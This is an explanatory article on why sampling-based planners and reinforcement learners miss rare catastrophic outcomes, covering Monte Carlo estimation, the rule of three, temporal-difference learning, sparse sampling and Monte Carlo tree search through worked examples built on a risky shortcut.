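# How sampling makes planning and learning agents ignore rare outcomes

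## Rollouts, estimates and what it means to ignore a rare outcome

Artificial agents that plan or learn usually compare their options by averaging over a limited number of simulated or experienced outcomes. The average estimates an expected value that would take too much computation to calculate exactly. It accounts for common outcomes fairly well but often misses rare ones. An outcome with a probability of one in a thousand is absent from most batches of a hundred samples, and an agent that has never sampled it will choose as though it could not happen. This neglect results from the sampling itself, without any programmer having to write it in, and it can lead an agent whose stated goal is the best average result to choose an action whose true average result is terrible.

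### Agents, rewards and values

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour from rewards. An *agent* is anything that makes decisions, such as a program that plays a game or steers a car. Everything outside the agent is the *environment*, and a *state* is a description of the environment at one moment. In each state the agent picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions, which gives either one action for each state or a probability for each action in that state. The usual mathematical model of this process is the Markov decision process, which *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) defines as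 a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward function, an initial state and a discount factor.

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. It enters the *return*, which is the total reward over an episode (one run from start to finish):

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, it counts for 0.86, and after 17 steps it would count for 0.84. This is discounting for time, which is unrelated to the discounting of probabilities.

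Each return comes from a single run. The *value function*, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, predicts the average return from a given state if the agent follows a given policy. The related action-value function, or Q, gives the average return when the agent first takes a particular action and then follows its policy. Agents observe returns but need values to choose well, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes many learning algorithms as centred on estimating values accurately. The standard goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return. Murphy notes that this is an instance of maximizing expected utility, a much older principle from decision theory. For each option, the agent multiplies the worth of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the largest sum.

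### The shortcut example

Suppose that an agent can either take a shortcut or wait. Waiting pays 0. The shortcut pays +1 with probability 0.999 and −10,000 with probability 0.001; one may think of a little time saved and of a crash. The episode ends there, so the return is simply the one reward. The expected value of the shortcut is

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × (−10,000) = 0.999 − 10 = −9.001.

In the notation above, Q is −9.001 for the shortcut and 0 for waiting, so an agent that maximizes expected value waits. A policy that tossed a fair coin between them would give the starting state a value of about −4.5. The crash contributes −10 to the shortcut's expected value and the safe passage contributes not quite +1, so waiting is better only because of an event that happens once in a thousand attempts. An agent that ignores this event values the shortcut at about +1 and takes it.

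Researchers test planning algorithms on similar problems. Those in *Beyond Expected Values* (2026) include a road network in which fast routes such as highways usually work out well but carry a risk of rare, extreme penalties, and a grid in which a random wind can push an agent on the short route off a cliff. In the paper's benchmarks, the action with the best average differs from the action with the best "conditional value at risk", a measure that averages only over the worst share of outcomes, so an agent needs some aversion to risk to prefer the second action. The shortcut example requires no such aversion, because waiting already has the better average.

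The expected value in the shortcut example counts the crash at its full weight, so the objection by Brázdil and colleagues that maximizing expected payoff "ignores low probability catastrophic events" is not literally true there. Their concern is that a maximizer will accept a small chance of catastrophe for a large enough payoff. If the payoff for a safe passage rises from 1 to 20, the expected value of the shortcut becomes 19.98 − 10 = 9.98, and the maximizer now takes it and accepts one crash in a thousand attempts. Brázdil and colleagues would instead cap the probability of reaching a failure state and maximize the expected payoff under that cap. Whether such a cap is wise is a question about which goal designers should give an agent, and it is separate from neglect through sampling, where the agent fails to achieve the goal it was given.

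### Why planners and learners sample

An agent can arrive at its values by *planning*, which means using a model to predict the consequences of actions before taking any, or by reinforcement learning, which means acting, observing the rewards and adjusting. *Planning in Markov Decision Processes with Gap-Dependent Sample Complexity* (2020) contrasts the learner, which acts in an environment it does not know, with the Monte Carlo planner, which uses samples from a simulator to recommend an action for the current state.

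Agents often combine planning and learning. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent first learns a model of its environment from experience (a *world model*), then plans or trains inside it. Murphy explains that without a model, an agent may have to interact with its environment a great many times before it finds a good policy, which is a problem when real interactions are expensive.

Computing an exact expected value requires every possible outcome and its probability. This is easy for the shortcut but infeasible for most practical problems. If each step has ten possible results and an episode lasts twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences to add up. Some problems have a structure that makes the sum manageable. Murphy explains that when the model is known and the states and actions fit into a table, dynamic programming finds the best policy by combining the solutions of smaller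 subproblems. Usually, however, the model is unknown or there are too many states, and *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) describes reaching the optimum as typically intractable. Sampling avoids the need to add up every outcome. It also works when nobody can write down the probabilities, because a simulator can produce outcomes at the right frequencies without listing them.

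A *rollout* is one simulated course of events that follows from an action. The planner runs n of them, notes the return of each, and takes the average:

estimated Q = (G₁ + G₂ + … + Gₙ) / n.

This is a *Monte Carlo estimate*. In the simple version described in *Planning with External Events* (2013), a program simulates a plan repeatedly, with outside events occurring at random according to their given probabilities. In one traced run, a plan that includes a flight to Seattle goes well until the last moment of the flight, when a taxi moves to the Seattle airport and the plan fails. The program records the step that failed and the event responsible, then starts another run. As the number of runs grows, the share that end in a particular kind of failure converges to the probability of that failure.

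Estimates converge only in the long run, but a planner has to stop sooner, and how soon depends on when it plans. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (Ross, Pineau and colleagues, 2014) surveys methods for agents that see only part of the state. Some of these methods compute in advance what to do in every situation, which often takes more than an hour for a large problem. Others plan "online", looking ahead from only the current situation before each action. They have to finish in the time available, so a vehicle approaching a junction, for example, cannot wait for its averages to converge.

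A learner also samples, even if it has no simulator. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* describes the basic cycle, in which the agent observes the state, applies an action, and observes the next state and the reward. Each attempt at the shortcut is then one draw from the real distribution of outcomes. Without a simulator, the learner can average only over its own past attempts and cannot quickly generate a thousand more.

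Corso, Kim and colleagues note in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) that failures in safety-critical systems are so improbable that evaluation by plain Monte Carlo sampling is inefficient. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) went further, claiming that where failures are extremely rare, any technique that relies on plain Monte Carlo ought to fail to give the necessary guarantees, and that this covered "perhaps 99%" of the reinforcement-learning literature of the time. The percentage is plainly a guess, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because averaging over naturally occurring outcomes was, and still is, the ordinary way to train and evaluate agents.

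### Explicit and implicit discounting

Some decision theorists have recommended ignoring small probabilities on purpose. In 1714, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero, in response to his own puzzle about a game with an infinite expected value. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton gave the name "Nicolausian discounting" to the rule of setting small probabilities to zero and then maximizing expected utility. *Explicit probability discounting* covers this rule and others that reduce small probabilities before calculating expected utility.

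Anyone can read the threshold in such a rule and dispute it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the naturalist Buffon wrote in 1777 that he would disregard any probability of 1/10,000 or less, because a healthy man of fifty-six disregards his chance of dying within the next day, which is about that large. In the shortcut example, the crash has a probability of 0.001, so an agent using Buffon's threshold takes it into account and waits. With a threshold of 1/100, the agent ignores the crash and takes the shortcut. It is doubtful that anyone should adopt the second threshold, partly because the probability of the crash is known. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* finds that ignoring small probabilities is much harder to defend when they are known chances than when they are vague personal estimates of how the world works.

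*Implicit probability discounting* means behaving as if an unlikely outcome had a lower probability than it has, often zero, because of how an agent computes or learns and not because of a rule it was given. Suppose a planner is instructed to maximize expected value, its simulator produces the crash with the correct probability, and it has time for a hundred rollouts of the shortcut. In roughly nine decisions out of ten, no rollout contains a crash, so every return is +1, the estimate is exactly +1, and the planner takes the shortcut. An observer who saw only these choices might well infer that the planner ignores outcomes with probabilities below a threshold of about 1/100, but the program contains no such threshold, and it would be accurate to document it as an expected-value maximizer.

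A sampling planner doesn't behave exactly like an agent with an explicit rule, because its estimate depends on which outcomes it happens to draw. An agent that ignores every outcome with a probability below 1/100 takes the shortcut every time. A planner with a hundred rollouts will occasionally draw a crash, and a single crash lowers its estimate to (99 − 10,000)/100 = −99.01, about eleven times worse than the true value, so it waits. The explicit rule also removes improbable outcomes one at a time, which sampling does not do. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large N. Every prize has a probability below the threshold, so the simplest explicit rule leaves nothing to evaluate, although the game is obviously worth playing. A planner that drew a hundred of these prizes would miss nearly all the others but still arrive at a sensible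 average, because the prizes it missed resemble the ones it drew. Missing an outcome does harm when the outcome is both rare and very different from the rest, as the crash is.

### Three sources of neglect

An agent may take the shortcut because it never sampled the crash, because its model does not include the crash, or because something reduced the penalty before it reached the agent's calculations. These three causes look the same from outside but need different remedies. More samples help only if the agent could have sampled the crash but did not.

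In that case the simulator is sound, but the planner stopped sampling too early. A million rollouts of the shortcut would include about a thousand crashes and give an estimate close to −9. The planner needs only more computing time to run them. More sampling is much less attractive for an agent that learns by acting, because every crash that improves its estimate is real. At these odds, it would need a thousand attempts on average to have its first crash, and would lose 10,000 when it did.

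Suppose that the crash is missing from the model, perhaps because the programmer left it out of the simulator or because the agent learned its world model from records in which nobody had crashed. A million rollouts will then return +1 a million times. Because the returns do not vary, the estimate looks perfectly reliable by the usual statistical signs, and further rollouts only add to the false confidence. Only changing the model can fix the error. New data from the real environment may do this for a learned model, but no number of samples from the model can replace that data. A model that includes the crash can still reverse the decision if it understates the true probability by a factor of slightly more than ten, because the shortcut breaks even at a crash probability of 1 in 10,001.

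Finally, the agent may experience the crash at its true frequency but record too small a loss. Some training programs clip rewards, forcing each one into a fixed range. With a range from −1 to +1, the crash counts as −1 and the shortcut appears to be worth 0.999 − 0.001 = 0.998. Even unlimited experience would only bring the agent's estimate closer to that wrong figure. An ordinary discount factor can have a similar effect when the damage arrives late. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10,000 that comes 500 steps after the choice counts for about 66, and the shortcut appears to be worth roughly +0.93. Although a designer who sets γ to 0.99 may be said to have asked for this result, designers commonly choose γ to make learning quick and stable, without considering how it affects a delayed catastrophe.

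## Why a finite sample misses outcomes rarer than one in the sample size

Suppose that the simulator is correct and the penalty reaches the planner at full size, so that only the luck of the draw can mislead it. Each rollout of the shortcut ends safely with probability 0.999. The rollouts are independent, so the chance that all N of them end safely is 0.999 multiplied by itself N times. For any outcome of probability p, the chance that it is absent from N samples is

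(1 − p)^N.

By this formula, the chance of missing the one-in-a-thousand crash is 90.5% with 100 rollouts, 36.8% with 1,000 and 5.0% with 3,000. When p is small, the formula is very nearly e^(−Np), so the chance depends almost entirely on Np, the expected number of times the outcome appears in the sample. With 1,000 rollouts, the crash appears once on average, but more than a third of the time it doesn't appear at all. If an outcome is ten times rarer than one in the sample size, about nine batches in ten will miss it, whether a batch holds a hundred samples or a million.

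### The rule of three

Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 5% and solving for N gives about 3/p. The planner needs roughly 3,000 rollouts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash, and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. Statisticians use the same calculation in reverse and call it the "rule of three": if an event has not occurred in N trials, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/N. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug regulators require it for side effects that never appeared in a trial because the drug may still cause them, as the review *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out.

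For a planner with a hundred safe rollouts, the upper limit on the crash probability is 3%. At that probability the shortcut would be worth about −299, so the rollouts are compatible with any value from −299 to +1. The planner would need about 30,000 rollouts without a crash to be 95% confident that the true probability is below the break-even point of 1 in 10,001. A planner that only averages its returns ignores this uncertainty and in effect treats the crash probability as zero.

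Replacing the zero with 3/N would be a poor fix. The same limit applies to every imaginable harmful event that has not yet occurred, so a planner that assigned each of them a 3% probability would reject almost every action, including waiting. The drug-safety review mentions a milder form of this problem, in which the rule overestimates the frequency of some unobserved side effects.

### How accurately a sample measures a small probability

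Seeing one crash is still a long way from knowing how often crashes happen. Count each rollout as 1 if it ends in a crash and 0 if it does not. The standard deviation of the average of N such counts is the square root of p(1 − p)/N. Dividing by p expresses this as a share of the quantity being estimated, which is the relative error:

√((1 − p) / (Np)).

For the crash, the relative error is 316% with 100 rollouts, 100% with 1,000 and 58% with 3,000. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) solves the formula for N and finds that a relative error of δ takes about 1/(pδ²) samples. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100/p samples, or 100,000 rollouts of the shortcut. Engineers who need failures to be very rare have to run far more. *Rare-Event Simulation of Outage Probability in GSC/MRC Systems under Rician Fading* (2025), which concerns failing radio links, gives the example of a probability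 of 10⁻⁹. Estimating it to within 5%, with 95% confidence, takes 1.54 × 10¹² samples, or almost eighteen days at a million simulations a second.

According to *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021), the error should be measured against p because an estimate of a tiny probability means little unless its error is small compared with that probability. An estimate of zero for the crash probability is wrong by only 0.001, but that is 100% of the true figure, and with the penalty of 10,000 it produces an error of ten points in the value. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) shows that if events become rarer faster than the sample grows, so that Np shrinks towards zero, the probability that the estimate misses any fixed relative accuracy approaches one.

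A planner can often choose well with much less accuracy than this. In the shortcut example, with 10,000 rollouts or fewer, a single crash is enough to pull the estimate below zero. The planner then chooses wrongly only if it sees no crash, so 3,000 rollouts give the right choice 95% of the time. So few are enough because the crash penalty is much larger than the gain. If the penalty were 1,100, the shortcut would be worth −0.101, and a planner with 100,000 rollouts would still take it about 17% of the time, though it would lose only about a tenth of a point on average each time it did.

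### An unbiased estimate that is usually wrong

A Monte Carlo estimate from a correct simulator is *unbiased*: if many planners each drew their own batch, the mean of their estimates would settle at the true value. This holds for batches of a hundred as much as for batches of a million. For the shortcut, batches of a hundred give the following estimates:

| Crashes in 100 rollouts | Chance | Estimated value |
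|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | +1 |
| 1 | 9.1% | −99.01 |
| 2 | 0.4% | −199.02 |
| 3 or more | under 0.02% | −299.03 or lower |

The average of these estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is −9.001, which is the shortcut's true value. Yet no batch of a hundred can produce an estimate close to −9. About nine planners in ten overvalue the shortcut by ten points, while most of the others undervalue it by ninety. These errors cancel in the average, but each planner acts on its own estimate, so about nine in ten still take the shortcut.

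Experimenters normally check the spread of their results before trusting the average. The usual error bar comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws follows a bell curve whose width one can estimate from the sample. When all hundred returns are +1, the error bar has zero width, although the true standard deviation of the estimate is about 32. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found a similar weakness in tests of language models, where these error bars were usually much too narrow on small benchmarks. They consider them appropriate only for benchmarks with thousands of examples. Even thousands may be too few for a rare event, because the error bar depends on how many times the event appears in the sample. With 3,000 rollouts of the shortcut, one batch in twenty still has an error bar of zero width.

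### Choosing among many options

Most planners compare more than two actions. Suppose there are twenty shortcuts, all with the same odds, and the planner runs 3,000 rollouts of each. Each shortcut has a 5.0% chance of looking perfectly safe, so the chance that at least one looks safe is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The planner then takes a shortcut that looks safe, because its estimated value of +1 is better than the 0 from waiting. With a single shortcut, the same number of rollouts per option led to the wrong choice only 5% of the time.

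Bringing the error back to 5% takes about 6,000 rollouts of each shortcut, or 120,000 in total. The number needed per shortcut grows only with the logarithm of the number of shortcuts. If a planner with a fixed budget of 3,000 rollouts divides them among the twenty shortcuts, each gets 150, and at least one will almost certainly look safe.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, proved that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate tends to be one that is too high. Murphy shows how the optimizer's curse affects a learning agent. From its starting state, the agent can go right and end with a reward of 0, or go left to a state with many actions, each of which gives a highly variable reward that averages −0.1. Going left is worse on average, but the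 highest of so many noisy estimates is likely to be positive, so the agent may go left.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), which covers experiments that compare several treatments, distinguishes two measures of error: the gap between the winner's estimate and the best true value available, and the gap between that estimate and the winner's own true value. With the twenty shortcuts, the first gap is only 1, since the planner expects +1 and the best true value available is 0. The second is about 10, since the shortcut it picked is really worth −9.001. Measuring only the first gap would miss most of the error.

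Choosing the option with the highest estimate makes a planner neglect rare losses, but it also makes the planner pursue rare gains. For example, a planner might be offered twenty lottery tickets, each of which loses 1 with probability 0.999 and wins 500 with probability 0.001, for an expected value of about −0.5. If it samples only one ticket a hundred times, it will most likely see no win and rightly decline it. But if it samples each of the twenty tickets a hundred times, there is about an 86% chance that at least one will show a win. The planner will then value that ticket at about +4 or more and buy it.

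### Repeated decisions

A crash risk of one in a thousand per trip adds up over many trips. An agent that takes the shortcut a thousand times has a 63% chance of crashing at least once (1 − 0.999^1,000). If it values each trip at +1, it expects to gain 1,000 in total, while the true expectation is a loss of about 9,000. A planner that draws a hundred new rollouts before each decision does slightly better. It sees a crash in its rollouts before about 95 of the thousand decisions and waits each time, which lowers its chance of crashing to about 60%.

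That planner keeps crashing because it discards each batch of rollouts after use. Over the thousand decisions it runs 100,000 rollouts of the same shortcut, and about a hundred of them contain a crash. If it averaged over all its rollouts so far, it would have 3,000 by its thirtieth decision and would probably stop taking the shortcut.

Developers of language models face the same arithmetic on a larger scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that developers typically test a model on hundreds to thousands of queries before users send it billions a day. If the i-th of n queries has a probability pᵢ of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

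1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

which can be large even when every pᵢ is tiny. Their remedy begins with the probability that a query produces a harmful answer. For many behaviours they can compute this from the probabilities that the model assigns to its possible outputs, without waiting for a harmful answer to appear. A query that drew a safe reply may have a probability of one in ten thousand or one in ten, and a plain count of failures treats the two alike. Jones and colleagues then extrapolate from the highest probabilities in the test set to those they expect in a larger one. From 900 queries they forecast the risk for 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method relies on the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so an unlucky set can mislead it, and a small set may not reveal how the extremes behave.

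### Learning a rare event from its commoner steps

The calculations for the shortcut treat each rollout as a single draw that either contains the crash or does not. Many accidents happen in stages, however, and each stage is much more common than the whole sequence. An agent can then estimate the stages separately, and the usual way to do so is *temporal-difference learning*, or TD learning. A Monte Carlo learner has to wait for the end of an episode before it has a return to average, whereas a TD learner, as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* explains, can update its estimate after every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the basic update, which in simplified notation is

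V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)].

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, r is the reward it received on the way, and α is a small step size. The agent moves its estimate for s a little towards r plus its current estimate for s′. Using one estimate to correct another is called *bootstrapping*.

Suppose the crash on the shortcut takes three steps. The car skids with probability 0.1, a skid becomes a spin with probability 0.1, and a spin ends in a crash with probability 0.1. At each stage the car otherwise recovers and the agent collects its +1. The crash still has a probability of 0.001, and the values follow from the last stage backwards, with γ = 1:

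V(spin) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10,000) = −999.1

V(skid) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−999.1) = −99.01

V(shortcut) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−99.01) = −9.001

An agent that observes a hundred single steps from each of the three states sees each dangerous step about ten times. Multiplying the three observed frequencies gives the crash probability with a relative error of about 54%. Three hundred complete rollouts would contain no crash 74% of the time, and matching the accuracy of the single-step estimate would take about 3,400 rollouts. With six such stages, the crash would have a probability of one in a million, and six hundred single steps would estimate it as accurately as about 1.5 million rollouts.

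Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, proved that the advantage of TD over Monte Carlo depends on how often other paths lead into the same intermediate states. Suppose every episode begins at the start of the shortcut, and 3,000 episodes include 300 skids, 30 spins and 3 crashes. TD multiplies the frequencies of the steps, 300/3,000 × 30/300 × 3/30, and gets 3/3,000, the same as the Monte Carlo estimate. If none of the 30 spins had ended in a crash, both methods would have given zero. Cheikhi and Russo give the example of a shop that tests a hundred web page designs, all leading to one checkout page. Monte Carlo estimates the sales from each design using only the visitors who saw it. TD estimates the sale rate at the checkout from all visitors together, then multiplies it by the share of each design's visitors who clicked through. Similarly,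 a driving agent could learn what follows a skid from every road where it has skidded.

Bootstrapping also changes what an agent learns from a lucky escape. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), Sutton describes a game player who reaches an unfamiliar position, moves into one that has led to defeat 90% of the time, and then wins anyway. A learner that uses only final outcomes rates the unfamiliar position as good, while a TD learner rates it as bad because the next position usually leads to defeat. Similarly, if a car spins on a new road and recovers, a Monte Carlo learner records +1 for that road, while a TD learner that has already learned a low value for spins records a large loss.

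Cheng and Weare (2024), in *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, compared how much data least-squares temporal difference (TD) learning and Monte Carlo need in systems with n states, where the event of interest becomes exponentially rarer, or takes exponentially longer to occur, as n grows. Least-squares TD collects short stretches of experience, uses them to estimate how often each state leads to each other state, and solves the equations for all the values at once. Cheng and Weare proved that, under certain conditions, the data it needs for a fixed relative accuracy grows no faster than n³, while the data Monte Carlo needs can grow exponentially.

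Cheng and Weare ran experiments on a random walk along a line of n states, where n was 20, 40 or 80. The walk moved only between neighbouring states and tended to linger in the middle and at the two ends. They estimated the average time to reach either end and the probability of reaching the right end before the left. Monte Carlo's error grew exponentially with n, but TD's squared relative error grew more slowly than n³. In these tests TD used single steps, starting equally often from every state between the ends. For a slower version of the walk with 40 states, TD worked best with stretches of about 30 steps.

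The even spread of starting states was essential. When Cheng and Weare instead drew starting states in proportion to how often the walk naturally visits them, the error of TD also grew exponentially, and with 80 states the method usually failed to produce an estimate. A simulator can supply the even spread if it can begin a run in the middle of a spin. This deliberately departs from natural sampling, as does the reweighted sampling that engineers use to estimate rare failures. An agent that learns on real roads encounters only the spins that happen to occur, unless someone arranges more.

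TD also relies on the present state containing everything relevant to what comes next. In Sutton's example, TD would misjudge the unfamiliar position if the bad position usually leads to defeat but always leads to victory when the player arrives from the unfamiliar one. This error would be dangerous if an agent valued a skid on a cliff road according to its many skids on flat roads. Recording the road in the state would remove the error but, as Cheikhi and Russo observe of their web pages, it would also remove the shared experience that made TD efficient.

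The theorem covers a batch method with a separate value for each state. In ordinary online TD, where the agent updates its values as it goes, Cheng and Weare expect very slow convergence when the event takes a long time to occur. Sutton had pointed out one reason TD can learn slowly, which is that in its simplest form, the update after a final outcome changes only the value of the last state before it. When an agent whose estimates are all still +1 first crashes, it lowers only its estimate for the spin. Its estimate for the skid falls the next time a skid turns into a spin, and its estimate for the shortcut falls the next time it skids there after that.

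None of this helps if the crash happens in a single step, as in the original example. With no intermediate state to learn about, the agent can discover the danger only by sampling the crash itself, and the chance of missing it is again (1 − p)^N. Cheng and Weare's theorem effectively excludes such cases because it requires a path between states in which every step has a probability above some fixed level c, however rare the whole event becomes. Their bound also includes a factor of e^((ln c)²/β), where β describes how quickly long jumps become improbable. With c = 0.001 and β = 1, that factor is more than 10²⁰.

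For the one-step shortcut, the TD update keeps a running average of the rewards. If the step size is fixed, this average gives old rewards less and less weight. With α = 0.01, a crash lowers the estimate from +1 to −99.01, and the estimate rises above zero again after 459 safe passages. If an agent keeps taking the shortcut while it learns the value, its estimate will be positive about 63% of the time, however long it trains. A step size that shrinks as 1/N removes this effect because it makes the estimate the plain average of all N rewards.

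## How tree search drops unlikely branches

The shortcut is a single choice, but most planners have to look several steps ahead. They do this with a *search tree*. The root is the current state, and each available action adds a branch. Each branch splits into the action's possible outcomes, which lead to new states with their own actions. The planner then works back from the ends of the tree, averaging each action's outcomes by probability and giving each state the value of its best action.

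The full tree is usually far too large to build, so planners leave most of it out. Ross and colleagues give the usual reason for leaving out improbable branches, which is that they have little effect on the value. That is true when all outcomes are worth roughly the same, but not when an improbable outcome is far worse than the others, as the crash is.

### Sparse sampling

In sparse sampling, a method by Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng, the planner draws a batch of C outcomes for every action at every state in the tree and uses their frequencies in place of the true probabilities. Helmert and Keller (2019) write in their planning lecture slides, *Asymptotically Suboptimal Monte-Carlo Methods*, "Outcomes that were not sampled are ignored." With C = 50, the crash is missing from 95.1% of the batches. In the others, its frequency is at least 1/50, which is twenty times its true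 probability.

With |A| actions and a depth of D steps, the sampled tree has (|A|C)^D ends. A planner with a fixed budget must therefore draw fewer samples per action if it wants to look further ahead. For two actions and a budget of a million ends, the figures are:

| Depth in steps | Samples per action | Chance that a batch misses the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 500 | 60.6% |
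| 3 | 50 | 95.1% |
| 6 | 5 | 99.5% |

Averaging over the tree does not correct these misses. Suppose the agent first chooses between a main road, which gives a certain reward of 0.5, and a side road to a junction where it can take the shortcut or wait. The junction is worth 0 because waiting is the best action there. A planner that looks two steps ahead builds 500 copies of the junction and draws 500 samples of the shortcut for each copy. In about 61% of the copies, it finds no crash, plans to take the shortcut and records +1. In the rest, it finds a crash, plans to wait and records 0. The average is about 0.61, so the side road looks better than the main road. This is the optimizer's curse again, because the planner picks the best action in each copy separately and no copy can fall below 0 to balance those at +1.

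When the agent reaches the junction, the planner can use its whole search budget on the next step. It will almost certainly find the crash and wait, so the agent loses only the half point it would have earned on the main road. The loss would be larger if waiting at the junction carried a large penalty.

Given enough samples, sparse sampling is guaranteed to make close to optimal choices, however many states the problem has. But the number of samples needed can be very large. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool for such guarantees, requires about 2.3 million samples to place the estimate for the shortcut within nine points of its true value with 95% confidence, because the requirement grows with the square of the range of rewards. Ross and colleagues consider the sample counts in the theory infeasible under real time limits, but add that planners usually perform well with many fewer samples.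 However, good average performance is weak evidence about a problem whose value depends on one rare loss.

Planners with little time have to compromise on depth. *Think Fast and Far* (2026) reports that a planner with about a second per decision performed best with a tree of intermediate depth. Its rule of thumb is to look ahead about as many steps as the task would take if nothing were random. An accident that takes more steps than that to develop would lie outside the tree.

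### Monte Carlo tree search

Sparse sampling samples bad actions as often as good ones. *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) runs more simulations of the actions that have done well so far. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) divides each simulation into four stages. The planner follows a selection rule down the tree until it reaches a leaf, adds a new state there, plays on from that state with a simple default policy, and uses the result to update the statistics of every state it passed through.

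The usual selection rule is UCB1, from "upper confidence bound". At each state the planner picks the action i with the highest value of

X̄ᵢ + c√(ln n / nᵢ),

where X̄ᵢ is the average return of the action so far, nᵢ is the number of times the planner has tried it, n is the total number of tries at that state, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. The second term is a bonus for actions with few tries, so a larger c produces more exploration.

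With c = 1, UCB1 would send all but about seven of 3,000 simulations to the shortcut, as long as none crashed. The planner would then have a 95% chance of finding the crash, compared with 78% if it split the simulations equally between the shortcut and waiting. The planner keeps testing the action it overrates, and a single crash is enough to make it favour waiting.

In practice, the planner may not retest an action in this way if its early results are unlucky. Suppose the crash penalty is only 100. The shortcut is then worth about +0.9, and the planner should take it. There is a 2% chance that at least one of its first twenty tries ends in a crash. If only the twentieth does, the average falls to −4.05, and UCB1 with c = 1 will not try the shortcut again until n exceeds 10¹⁴². The bonus grows without limit, so in theory the planner always returns, but in practice it has abandoned a good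 action because of one early crash.

Deeper states also receive fewer simulations. If each step offers two actions with five equally likely outcomes each, and the planner divides 100,000 simulations evenly, then 10,000 reach each possible state after one step, 1,000 after two and 100 after three. If the shortcut at that depth has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a crash, there is a 90.5% chance that no simulation from a given state will include the crash, even if all 100 take the shortcut. If the planner instead uses nearly all its simulations on one favoured action at each step, about 800 reach each state along that line, and the chance of missing the crash falls to 45%. Adaptive search therefore checks its preferred plan more thoroughly than an even division would, but it may still miss a danger several steps ahead.

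The final stage adds another error. In the standard version, the value of a state is the average return of all simulations that have passed through it, including those that took actions the planner has since rejected. If one of the first thousand simulations at the junction ends in a crash, the junction's value falls from about +1 to about −9, although the agent could wait there and lose nothing. Further simulations in which the agent waits would raise the average, but only to −0.5 after about 18,000 visits in total. With a small c, the planner rarely visits a state with such a low value.

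*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) makes a related criticism of POMCP, the best-known version of MCTS for agents that see only part of the state. The paper rates POMCP among the best planners in practice but warns that UCB can make it "overly greedy" and that its worst-case running time is extremely poor.

A larger constant reduces the risk of abandoning a good action. Kim and colleagues explain that, in theory, the constant should be √2 times the depth of the tree for rewards between 0 and 1, and should grow with the range of rewards. For the shortcut it would be about 14,000. A constant that large makes the bonus outweigh the actual returns for thousands of simulations, so the planner divides its tries almost equally among the actions and, if there are many, gives each too few to find a rare crash.

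### Experiments with rare catastrophes

Kim and colleagues tested this dilemma on a *two-armed bandit*, a problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options ("arms") with unknown rewards. The first arm normally gave a reward of about −30 and the second about −70. In the hard setting, but not the easy one, each arm also had a 10% chance of a reward of −1,000. The first arm was better in both settings. They ran UCB1 with constants of 50 and 400 for 10,000 plays and averaged the results over a thousand runs. Neither constant worked well in both settings. In the hard setting, UCB1 with c = 50 chose the better arm only about 60% of the time, not much more than the 50% expected from choosing at random.

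Early bad luck probably causes much of this. There is a 33% chance that exactly one of the first five plays of the better arm results in the catastrophe. Its average is then about −224, below the other arm's true average of −163. If the other arm's estimate is accurate, UCB1 with c = 50 will not return to the better arm until roughly the 3,200th play.

The agent in the hard setting had trouble comparing two arms whose averages differed by 36 when single rewards could differ by almost a thousand. It did not overlook the catastrophe, since an event with a probability of 10% is hardly rare and happens about a thousand times in 10,000 plays. The experiment is therefore good evidence that large penalties disrupt adaptive search, but it does not measure how often such a search misses an event entirely.

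Kim and colleagues proposed three remedies:

- *Adaptive UCB* runs two UCB1 policies, one with a small constant and one with a large constant, and learns which of them earns more. It chooses between them by *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing a plausible average reward for each option from what the agent knows so far and taking the option with the higher draw.
- *Thompson sampling with a mixture model* keeps catastrophic and ordinary rewards apart. The agent estimates the average of each group and the probability of each, then combines them.
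- *Splitting*, which comes from rare-event simulation, copies any simulation that gets close to the catastrophe and continues each copy separately. The planner averages the results of the copies, so it learns more about the danger without counting it more heavily.

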